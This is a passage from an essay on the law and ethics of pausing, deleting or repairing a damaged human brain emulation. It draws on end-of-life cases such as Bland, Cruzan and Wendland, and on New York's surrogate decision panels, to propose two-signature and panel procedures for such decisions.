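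In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court preferred the trial judge's approach but agreed that James's decline had justified the Court of Appeal's later decision. Lady Hale wrote that decision-makers must consider the patient's social and psychological welfare as well as his medical condition, and must try to see matters from his point of view. She said that treatment can be worthwhile even if it doesn't cure him, and that "recovery" means returning to a quality of life he would think worth having, which may fall far short of good health. She also approved of the trial judge's caution about ruling in advance for a patient whose condition was fluctuating.

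### Why Wendland's case is closer

Mara's emulation is more like Robert Wendland than Nancy Cruzan or Anthony Bland. Wendland let only certain carers bathe him and lashed out when he was tired of therapy. The emulation recognises the voice of Mara's husband and is frightened in the evenings. Lord Goff could say there was nothing to weigh because Bland felt nothing, but anyone deciding for this emulation must weigh its good and bad days. Like Wendland, it isn't dying, and the people closest to it disagree.

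Under the California standard, Mara's daughter would need strong evidence before anyone could delete the emulation. Mara's signed instruction might remove that requirement, if it binds the emulation at all. If the instruction counts only as evidence, its phrase "no longer myself" is hardly more precise than Robert's remarks. An English judge would ask whether the emulation's life is worth having from its own point of view, and would probably want to know a lot about its better days.

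The comparison depends on the emulation being conscious, which may be impossible to establish. If it feels nothing, its situation is closer to Bland's. But a court that wrongly treated it as unconscious would skip the weighing, so Wendland's case is the safer model when consciousness is in doubt.

### Switching off and erasing

English law distinguishes a doctor who withdraws life support from one who gives a lethal injection. Lord Goff classed withdrawal as an omission, because the doctor stops holding off a condition the patient already has. A lethal injection is murder, even if the motive is kind. Goff conceded that people might call the distinction hypocritical, since the patient dies either way and the injection may be gentler. He thought the difference ultimately lay in the doctor's duties, because a doctor may have no duty to continue useless treatment, but killing is never part of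 caring for a patient.

Stopping an emulation's computer resembles withdrawing life support in one way, since the laboratory stops supplying something the emulation needs. But an illness can kill a patient who is taken off life support, whereas a stopped emulation stays on the disk exactly as it was until someone erases it. Erasing it is much closer to giving a lethal injection. A proxy's authority to switch an emulation off should therefore not include authority to erase it.

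A laboratory might try to get around this by no longer paying a storage company and letting it wipe the disk. On Goff's reasoning, calling this an omission would not excuse the laboratory if it had a duty to keep the file. The rules for emulations should impose that duty explicitly.

### Patients who never die

Sandberg advises playing safe about whether emulations are conscious. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his conclusion that if it is unethical to pull the plug on a human in some condition, it is also unethical to pull the plug on an emulation in that condition. Under this rule, laboratories could accumulate damaged emulations that need expensive care, no longer help improve the technology and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

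The problem could become much larger than its medical equivalent, because patients eventually die. If ten patients a year enter a long-term ward and each lives thirty more years, the ward levels off at 300. If a laboratory produces ten damaged emulations a year and may never switch one off, it will have 1,000 after a century, and the number will keep rising. Cheaper computing might keep the bill manageable, but nobody can promise that to a person about to be scanned.

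Sandberg's argument also doesn't settle who would pay to keep an emulation running. Lady Hale pointed out in James's case that the Court of Protection can refuse consent to a treatment but cannot order doctors to provide one. If an emulation had only the equivalent protection, a judge could forbid the laboratory from deleting it but couldn't order the laboratory to run it.

The weakest point in the argument is the phrase "pulling the plug". Pulling the plug on a patient who depends on a machine kills her, but it need not kill an emulation if somebody has saved its state. If an emulation deserves the same protection as its human counterpart, Sandberg's argument rules out most deletions of conscious emulations, but it doesn't obviously rule out pausing them. Sandberg raised the alternative himself in the talk that Gizmodo reported, when he asked whether people would pull the plug on an emulation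 or store it indefinitely.

### What a pause changes

The judges demanded strong evidence because a patient who dies cannot come back. The laboratory can restart a paused emulation if the pause turns out to be a mistake, so a proxy should need much less evidence for a short pause than for deletion.

A pause also weakens the usual argument for ending a life of suffering. The California judges describe a 1985 New Jersey ruling, *Matter of Conroy*, which would let a proxy stop treatment without any evidence of the patient's wishes if her pain was so severe and unavoidable that treating her would be inhumane. An emulation's pain is rarely unavoidable, because a pause ends it at once, so anyone who wants to delete the emulation needs a further reason.

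The usual argument for enduring the suffering is weaker too. A patient who hopes for a new treatment has to live through the bad years until it arrives, but an emulation can be paused until then. Keeping the emulation running is also a less safe default than continuing treatment was for Cruzan, who apparently felt nothing, because nobody can undo the harm of each frightened evening. The majority's argument about correctable mistakes, which favoured continuing treatment for Cruzan, seems to favour pausing an emulation in distress.

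### Whether a pause harms the emulation

A paused emulation has no experiences, so it cannot be bored, lonely or afraid. When it restarts, it continues from the same moment, and might finish a sentence it began ten years earlier. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always stops a person's experience and identity irreversibly. A pause that ends involves no suffering and stops experience and identity only temporarily. It postpones the emulation's good days without taking any away, as long as there is money to run it later.

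Anyone who accepts that a person can survive a temporary halt in brain activity has little reason to think that a pause in itself destroys an emulation. Surgeons already cool some patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and those patients wake with their memories. It would be hard to maintain that they died during the operation. Some people would still fear a pause. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an imaginary patient who refuses an operation that would shut down his brain for an hour, because he has read that consciousness emerges from the brain's activity and concludes that whoever woke up would not be him.

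The stronger objection to pausing Mara's emulation for thirty years is that her husband will probably be dead when it restarts. The emulation could wake with its memory repaired but with nobody left whose voice it knows. A proxy who pauses it to wait for a cure may be giving up what it most clearly values, and should at least ask her husband to record his voice first. He would also lose his visits, but that harms him rather than the emulation.

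Very short pauses might serve as treatment. Since the fear comes in the evenings, the laboratory could pause the emulation each afternoon and restart it in the morning. This would help if something about the simulated evening frightens it. If it becomes frightened after being awake for a certain number of hours, the fear will come the next day instead. A week's trial would probably show which is true, at far less risk than editing the emulation's mind.

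### When a pause becomes a death

A pause that never ends stops the emulation's experience as completely as deletion would. The only difference is that someone could still restart it, which matters little if nobody intends to. People might accept an endless pause more readily than deletion because nobody has to admit to ending anything. Mara's husband could tell himself that the emulation was resting, her daughter would have what she wanted, and the laboratory would save electricity. Everyone would be satisfied, so no one would take the case to court.

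A proxy who orders a pause should say what would end it. The order might require a restart once a memory repair works in isolated circuits, and set a review in two years if that hasn't happened. If the proxy can't describe anything that would lead to a restart, they are choosing to stop the emulation permanently and should need nearly as much evidence as they would to delete it.

They shouldn't need quite as much, because an endless pause allows time for unforeseen discoveries. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court counted "advancements in medical science" among the reasons for keeping a patient alive, without asking which advances were likely. A stored emulation can wait for such advances far longer than any patient can.

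### Whether copies make deletion less serious

Sandberg told Live Science that emulations might experience "partial deaths", in which one risks its life, is destroyed, and returns from a backup, losing only the memories formed since that backup. *Can software suffer?* (2014), his publisher's summary of the 2014 paper, raises the related question of what follows if somebody "kills" one version of an emulation while others keep running.

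How much an emulation loses when one version of it is deleted depends on what the other version contains. If the laboratory has two identical files of a paused emulation and erases one, the emulation loses only some protection against disk failure. If the surviving file is a week older than the erased one, the deletion destroys a week of the emulation's life. That loss seems small for Mara's emulation, which remembers almost nothing of the week. But the same reasoning would justify treating any week of its life as disposable because its memory is poor, which is an alarming conclusion about a patient with amnesia.

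Deleting one of two versions raises a new problem once they have run separately. Identity may be able to branch between copies, as Cerullo, a co-author of the biostasis survey, argues in a passage that Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes. But if someone deletes an emulation that is looking forward to hearing a familiar voice, that emulation never hears it, even if a lucid copy is still running. BioEdge also questions whether people who kept deleting copies could be respecting the software's dignity.

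In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson asks whether many copies of one mind would each have their own awareness or share a single one. He regards it as an open scientific question whether physics allows anyone to copy a human brain well enough to predict it. The emulation may therefore not be a good copy of Mara, but it can still be backed up, since an ordinary computer can duplicate a file exactly.

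Whether to keep the original scan is a separate decision. Mara's daughter could, without contradicting herself, ask the laboratory to delete the emulation but keep the scan, in case engineers can one day start a working emulation from it. She would still have to show that deletion is good for the damaged emulation.

### The risk of keeping a stored mind

A pause is almost harmless only if the stored state is safe. In the talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg warned that people might make bootleg copies of digital minds. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the laboratory might never notice the theft. The thief could then run the emulation as often as he liked, with no proxy, no advocate and no one to pause it when it was afraid. If the laboratory went bankrupt, its creditors might also sell the disks to a company that had never heard of Mara.

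An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Measure value to the emulation in good days, and count deletion as zero. Suppose there is a 5% chance that engineers will later repair the emulation, and that the repair would be worth 1,000 good days, a little under three years. The expected gain from storage is then 50 good days. Suppose there is also a 1% risk that somebody will misuse the stored state badly enough to cancel 10,000 good days. The expected loss is 100 good days, so storage has a net value of minus 50 and deletion is the better choice.

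If better security cuts the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 10 units. Storage then has a net value of 40, so pausing is the better choice. The emulation's condition and its chance of repair are the same in both versions, so the change in security alone accounts for the different result. The two choices are equal when the risk is 0.5%.

All of these numbers are made up, and a real proxy could not estimate them with any confidence. Some people would also refuse to weigh a life this way, and no judge following the Wendland ruling would accept a guess about the risk of theft as clear and convincing evidence for deletion. But the calculation shows a gap in the argument from correctable mistakes. The judges could assume that a mistaken decision to keep a patient alive could be corrected later, because nobody could steal Nancy Cruzan and make copies of her. If a stored emulation leaks,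 the laboratory can't undo the leak, so keeping the emulation can also be an irreversible mistake.

The risk of misuse also adds up over time. If it is 0.1% each year, the total passes 0.5% after about five years, and the pause loses its advantage unless the chance of repair has also grown. With these values, misuse is ten times as bad as repair is good, so another year of storage is worthwhile only if repair is at least ten times as likely as misuse in that year. This is another reason to review a pause regularly.

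A laboratory could exploit this reasoning by protecting its disks badly, so that deletion looks like the kindest option and it can stop paying for the emulation. The proxy should insist on better security before considering deletion on these grounds. In the example, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% would be worthwhile even if the emulation lost the equivalent of 39 good days.

### Custody as part of the proxy's job

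Deciding to pause an emulation includes deciding who will store it. A proxy choosing a nursing home for a patient looks at its staff and record. Similarly, the proxy for a paused emulation should ask who can open the file, how many copies exist and where they are, who checks for unauthorised restarts, and who takes over if the laboratory closes. The proxy should also be able to move the file to another custodian.

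Each extra backup of an emulation makes accidental loss less likely but theft more likely. Encrypting the file protects it from thieves, but if everyone who holds a key dies or forgets it, nobody can recover the emulation. Mara's husband probably won't know how to weigh these risks, so the money set aside for the emulation should pay for an independent security engineer as well as for storage.

Deletion requires the same care, because a copy can survive by mistake. The proxy might obtain any second approval required and the laboratory might erase the main file, while a backup remains on a disk that someone forgot to list. Everyone responsible for the emulation would then believe that it no longer existed. If a technician found the disk ten years later and started the emulation out of curiosity, it would wake up afraid, with no one looking after it.

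## Committees and decisions that need two signatures

An emulation stored for decades could outlast everyone who knew its donor. Hospitals already treat people in a similar position, whom American doctors call unrepresented patients. These patients lack capacity, have no applicable advance directive, and have no relative or friend available to decide for them. Many of the procedures hospitals and legislators have created for making their decisions involve more than one person, so they may also suit an emulation like Mara's, whose two relatives disagree.

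### Patients with nobody to speak for them

*Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Patients in the ICU* (Pope, Bennett and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which 16% of patients admitted to an intensive care unit, and 5% of those who died in one, were unrepresented. National figures are much less certain. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* gives the US total as about 70,000 in 2017, but the Catholic Health Association's *Ethics frame how Catholic systems make care decisions for unrepresented patients* (2021) says apparently nobody tracks the number nationwide.

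These patients often stay in intensive care twice as long as others. Some doctors overtreat them for fear of being sued, and others withhold treatment because nobody is there to object. Some wait for an emergency, when the law presumes consent, while the patient gets worse.

In 2020 five states, including Oregon and Connecticut, let the attending doctor decide alone for patients who had no family or friends to decide for them. Alabama also involved an ethics committee, and Florida used an independent clinical social worker. Kim, Perkins and colleagues (2020) surveyed 66 staff at three nursing homes in Georgia for *Nursing Home Staff's Perceptions of Healthcare Decision Making for Unbefriended Residents*. Only eleven had taken part in such decisions, which were made mainly by the resident's own doctor or an in-house team.

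Pope and colleagues object to leaving the decision to the treating doctor. Doctors differ widely about what care is appropriate, and a doctor who doesn't have to explain a plan to anyone has less reason to think it through. The doctor may also have a conflict of interest, for instance if the hospital needs the bed.

For an emulation, the laboratory would be the equivalent of the treating doctor, and prisons may be a closer comparison than hospitals. *Incapacitated, Incarcerated Patients* (Chattopadhyay and Karel, 2025) reports that prison officials help make medical decisions for about half of prisoners who lack capacity, although twelve states forbid officials to act as surrogates. It concludes that officials are poorly suited to the role. Like a prison, a laboratory controls nearly everything about the life of the emulation it holds, so its agreement should not count as one of the two signatures.

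Pope and colleagues recommend a committee of three to five people, including a doctor, a nurse and someone who is neither, with nobody from the treating team. Most of the professional guidelines they compare also favour a committee, though the American College of Physicians prefers a court-appointed guardian. A committee of laboratory employees would share their employer's interests even if none of them had worked on the emulation. *Regional Unrepresented Patient Advocacy Committee as an Alternative for Decision Making* (Anderson-Shaw, 2019) explores a regional committee. One for emulations could serve several laboratories without depending on any of them.

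### New York's volunteer panels

Since the 1980s, New York has used outside panels to decide on major treatment for people with mental disabilities who have nobody to consent for them. A state agency appoints the volunteers who serve on the panels. Under the New York State Senate's *Surrogate decision-making committees and panels; organization*, each panel has four members, though three can hear a case. The members come from four groups: health professionals; lawyers; former patients or the relatives and advocates of disabled people; and others with expertise or interest in their care. Nobody who provides the patient's health care may sit on the panel.

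Justia's *Procedures of the Committees and Panels* (2022) describes how a case proceeds. Someone, often a staff member where the patient lives, files a declaration describing the treatment, its risks, the alternatives and the patient's own view. The hearing takes place at least five days after the panel's staff send out copies of the declaration, unless the case is urgent or those entitled to notice agree to an earlier hearing. The chair can demand records and order an independent assessment. The patient may attend and speak, and the members should interview her if practicable.

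The panel then decides whether there is clear and convincing evidence that she lacks capacity, and whether the treatment is more likely than not to be in her best interests. At least three members must agree on each point. If fewer than three agree that she lacks capacity, she makes the decision herself. The case stops if a close relative objects to the panel's involvement.

PsychiatryOnline reported in 2002 that the 14-page application took several days to several weeks to complete, and that the hearing followed in about 14 days on average. More recently, Policy Research Associates said that most decisions take 14 days from when the panel receives the case. It also lists decisions that panels cannot legally make, including those on emergency treatment, electroconvulsive therapy and sterilisation. The programme is still active. The EAC Network's *Surrogate Decision Making Committee (SDMC)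 Services* reports that the network, a non-profit that runs panels on Long Island, served 377 clients last year.

*Decision-Making Committee in Action* describes an elderly woman with an intellectual disability who had recently had a double mastectomy. A scan then showed something suspicious on an ovary. She made clear that she wanted no more doctors, needles or hospitals, and the professionals caring for her disagreed about whether to investigate. The panel listened to everyone, including her, and decided against further invasive procedures. The account is not neutral, because it comes from a nurse who had sided with the woman, but it does show a panel taking an incapacitated patient's objection seriously.

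There is little evidence about whether panels decide well. *When Others Must Choose* (1992), by the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, reports that the panels considered 168 cases from four counties between 1986 and 1991, and followed the doctors' recommendations in all but a few. The doctors may nearly always have been right, or the volunteers may have deferred to them. The Task Force took the figures as a sign that outside committees might not improve much on decisions made inside hospitals. It also thought volunteers could never handle every unrepresented patient in the state. Emulations would bring fewer cases, at least at first, but volunteers could be more deferential, because few of them could challenge an engineer's account of a scan.

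### A panel compared with one proxy

A panel for Mara's emulation might include a neurologist, an independent engineer, a lawyer and someone who has lived with a brain injury. None of them would inherit her money or miss her. But they might meet the emulation only once, on a good morning, and never see the fear that her husband has watched for months. Their involvement would also end with the hearing. If the decision turned out badly, no single member would have to answer for it, and perhaps none would find out.

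Pope and colleagues acknowledge that committees take more time and are prone to groupthink, in which members stop thinking critically because they want to agree. They suggest asking one member to argue for limiting treatment and another to argue for continuing it.

In 2026, written testimony to the Maryland General Assembly on a bill to create hospital surrogate committees argued that such a committee should be a last resort. That seems right for everyday decisions, such as who visits an emulation. For grave decisions, a committee can instead check a proxy who knows the patient. The Task Force proposed this for patients who were neither dying nor permanently unconscious. Their families could refuse life support only if a committee or court approved, even when nobody disagreed. The committee would confirm that the surrogate was acting in good faith and applying the right standards, but the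 surrogate and doctor would still make the decision.

### Waiting at a hundred times normal speed

If an emulation runs at 100 times normal speed, it experiences a ten-day wait for a decision as about two years and nine months. New York's usual 14 days would be nearly four years. Even an hour spent trying to reach an advocate by telephone would last more than four days for a frightened emulation.

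An automatic pause solves most of this problem. The software could pause the emulation as soon as anyone reported severe distress or filed for an urgent decision, and the emulation would experience nothing during the panel's ten days. Hospitals also have a default for patients who have no decision-maker available. In *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw*, a nurse describes doing everything to keep such a patient alive until staff can identify one. Both defaults keep options open, but the hospital patient has to live through the treatment in the meantime.

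If the emulation is content, slowing it to normal speed may be better than pausing it. The ten-day wait would then last ten days for the emulation too, and its visitors could keep coming.

People could also misuse an automatic pause. A daughter who wanted the emulation stopped could file one application after another and keep it paused for years without winning a case. Each pause should end after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless the panel extends it. A repeat application should not trigger another pause without new evidence. The panel would have to restart the emulation to interview it. The advocate should help choose when, because a laboratory could otherwise let the panel see the emulation only at its calmest.

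### What a second signature changes

New York already requires more signatures for more serious medical decisions. Under the New York State Senate's *Health care decisions for adult patients without surrogates* (2020), one practitioner can authorise routine treatment for an unrepresented hospital patient, but a second must independently agree to major treatment. Two practitioners can end life support only if the patient will die imminently even with treatment and continuing would violate medical standards. Otherwise a court must decide.

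A similar rule could require both the proxy and the independent advocate to agree before anyone deletes an emulation. Suppose each misjudges 32% of proposed deletions, the rate at which relatives mispredicted patients' choices in the pooled studies of surrogates. Nobody has measured this rate for advocates or for deletions. At that rate, a proxy deciding alone would approve 32 of every 100 unjustified deletions and 68 of every 100 justified ones. If the advocate must also agree, and the two err independently, they would approve only about 10 of the unjustified ones (0.32 × 0.32) but also only about 46 of the justified ones (0.68 × 0.68).

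The second signature has prevented 22 wrongful deletions and blocked 22 justified ones. If wrong and justified proposals are equally common, these two numbers are equal at any error rate, provided that both people err equally often and are as likely to approve a wrongful deletion as to refuse a justified one. The rule is then worth having only if a wrongful deletion is worse than a wrongful refusal. It usually is, because the proxy and advocate can reconsider a refusal, and pausing the emulation can spare it distress in the meantime. But if only one proposal in ten were wrong, the rule would be worth having only if a wrongful deletion were more than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

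A refusal also has to stay in force. If the laboratory could propose the same wrongful deletion five times, and the proxy and advocate judged it afresh each time, there would be about a 42% chance that they would approve it at least once.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the proxy and the advocate make mistakes independently. If both rely on a laboratory summary that leaves out the emulation's good mornings, they will probably make the same mistake. Suppose they share a source like this in half of all cases, and in those cases are always right or wrong together. They would approve about 21% of wrongful deletions, so the second signature would prevent 11 in every 100 instead of 22. If they always relied on the same source, it would prevent none. Each could also become careless, trusting the other to catch errors. If that raised both error rates to 45%, they would approve about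 20% of wrongful deletions even if their mistakes were independent.

The two should therefore learn about the emulation in different ways. The husband could rely on his visits, and the advocate could read the logs herself and consult an engineer from outside the laboratory. Each should write down their view before hearing the other's.

New York's requirement that three of four panel members agree seems better in theory than requiring a proxy and an advocate to agree. With the same 32% error rate and independent mistakes, a panel would approve about 10% of wrongful deletions, as the pair would, but 62% of justified ones, because one mistaken member could not block the decision. If only three members attended, all three would have to agree, and they would approve just 31% of justified deletions. But panel members hear the same witnesses, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A proxy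 and an advocate are more likely to know different things.

Requiring the advocate's signature makes her one of the decision-makers, so it matters even more that she reports the emulation's wishes separately from her own view.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

Nobody has tested any of these arrangements on an emulation. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the decisions, with more people involved when a mistake would be harder to undo.

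| Decision | Who can authorise it | Who settles a dispute | Emulation's state meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent pause | The proxy, the advocate or a technician on duty, acting alone | An outside panel, within 14 days | Paused |
| Relief of distress | The proxy for mild measures; the proxy and an independent expert for drastic ones | An outside panel | Normal speed, or paused if the distress is severe |
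| Repair | The proxy, after an independent engineer confirms a known error; the proxy and an outside panel if engineers are guessing | A court | Normal speed, or paused if the distress is severe |
| Change of character | A court, and only if the emulation does not resist | The same court | Normal speed, or paused if the distress is severe |
| Deletion | The proxy and the advocate together | A court, if either refuses or a close relative objects | Normal speed, or paused if the distress is severe |

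A technician can order an urgent pause alone because a mistaken pause of a few days does the emulation very little harm. If the advocate refuses a deletion, the refusal is not final because it can be taken to court, much as the Task Force would have let a family go to court if a committee turned down its request.

Suppose Mara's husband is the proxy, as he probably would be under American law, and her daughter proposes deletion because of the signed instruction. The emulation already runs at normal speed, so it can still have its good mornings and the husband's visits while the case continues. The advocate sees from the logs that it is frightened most evenings and orders a pause each afternoon. A panel reviews that order within two weeks. The husband refuses deletion. The daughter can ask a court to overrule him, but she would have to persuade a judge that "no longer myself" describes an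 emulation that still knows her father's voice. The judge might refuse deletion and order a longer pause with a review date.

Now suppose the husband dies and the daughter becomes the proxy. If one proxy could decide alone, she could have the emulation deleted that week, although nothing about it had changed. With two signatures she would also need to convince the advocate.

The advocate could order a pause if a husband insisted on running the emulation through every evening when it was frightened. The deletion rule would not stop him, because he would not be proposing to delete anything. Once the panel had extended the pause, the husband would have to show the panel why the emulation should run in the evenings again.
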